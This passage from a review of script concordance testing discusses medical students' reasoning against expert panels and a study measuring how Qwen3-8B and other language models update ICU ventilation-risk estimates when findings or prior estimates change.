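In the coherence data, not every model reacts to nearly every finding, which raises a question about McCoy and colleagues' results. Claude 4.5 Thinking made 737 non-zero updates on the 787 items, but GPT-5.2 made only 354, so it apparently left its belief unchanged more than half the time.

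### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An examinee could choose the panel's answer through faulty reasoning. To see how often this happens, Wan and colleagues had 209 medical students write down their reasoning before answering each question. Of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit, 1,673 (99.6%) came with reasoning that agreed with the experts'. Of the 315 that earned no credit, 312 came with faulty reasoning.

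These rates are probably too favourable, because Wan and colleagues used fairly simple cases and had changed or removed questions that badly split the panel. They also describe an earlier study in which paediatric trainees sometimes gave correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and sometimes reasoned soundly but gave answers that scored poorly.

One of their questions shows how the second mismatch can happen. A man has had pain in his upper abdomen for three days, and antacids relieve it. The panel's most common answer was that this makes an endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) much less appropriate. Many students assumed that the pain kept coming back, so they answered that an endoscopy was more appropriate and got no credit. Wan and colleagues accepted that the question was unclear and rewrote it. They mention "a significant number" of such students but count only three responses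 in which sound reasoning earned no credit because no expert had chosen that answer.

Wan and colleagues also defined correct reasoning as agreement with the experts, so their study cannot show whether the experts were right. If the panel gave fever too much weight, as the nurses and students in Yang and Thompson's study did, an examinee who weighted it correctly would lose credit. Scores rose with experience, but this does not rule out a shared error, since experienced clinicians are likely to share the panel's habits.

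### How close the test comes to actual reasons

A script concordance test comes closer to clinicians' actual reasons than rationale agreement does, because it records the direction and strength of each finding's effect on a clinician's judgement. The two Swedish GPs who drew opposite conclusions from emphysema might have answered +1 and −1. The test also covers findings that a clinician considers irrelevant, which a rationale would normally leave out.

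However, the clinician only states how a finding would change the likelihood, and nobody observes whether it does. The Plymouth GPs were often wrong when they made similar reports about their prescribing, although they were summarising 130 patients rather than judging one finding in one case. The test writer also chooses the diagnosis and the finding, so the test misses any cue the writer did not think of, such as the pallor the triage nurse never recorded. Naming a diagnosis may also influence the answer, since Nurek and Kostopoulou found that doctors interpret neutral findings as support for whichever diagnosis they already favour.

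Measuring the change directly avoids relying on these reports. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, did this with the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, Qwen3-8B estimated the risk that the patient would need one within 24 hours. The researchers then changed one part of the input at a time:

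- They kept the model's previous estimate fixed and changed the breathing measurements. A strong worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 percentage points on average, while a matching improvement lowered it by 26.
- They kept the measurements fixed and changed the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points.
- They added neutral information, which did not change the estimate at all.

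The first result could arise simply because a risk of 30% has more room to rise than to fall. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available, and the model still responded more to moderate and strong worsening than to improvement. This difference may be justified, because a drop in oxygen may be stronger evidence about a patient's risk than an equal rise.

The third result differs from that of McCoy and colleagues, who found that models react to irrelevant information. The models and the task were also different. A script concordance question pairs a finding with a diagnosis, which may suggest that the two are connected.

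Zeng and Zhang could also judge accuracy without a panel, because they knew which patients went on to need a ventilator. When Qwen3-8B was given its own previous assessment, its estimates became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error also rose in the seven other models they tested. But Qwen3-8B's AUC was about 0.54 with or without the previous assessment, barely better than guessing.

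Researchers could use the same design with doctors. Half the doctors would estimate the chest pain patient's risk of pulmonary embolism knowing about his swollen leg, and half would estimate it without knowing. The difference between the two averages would show how much the finding affected the group's judgement, without any doctor having to report what influenced them. Measuring its effect on one particular doctor would still take many vignettes.
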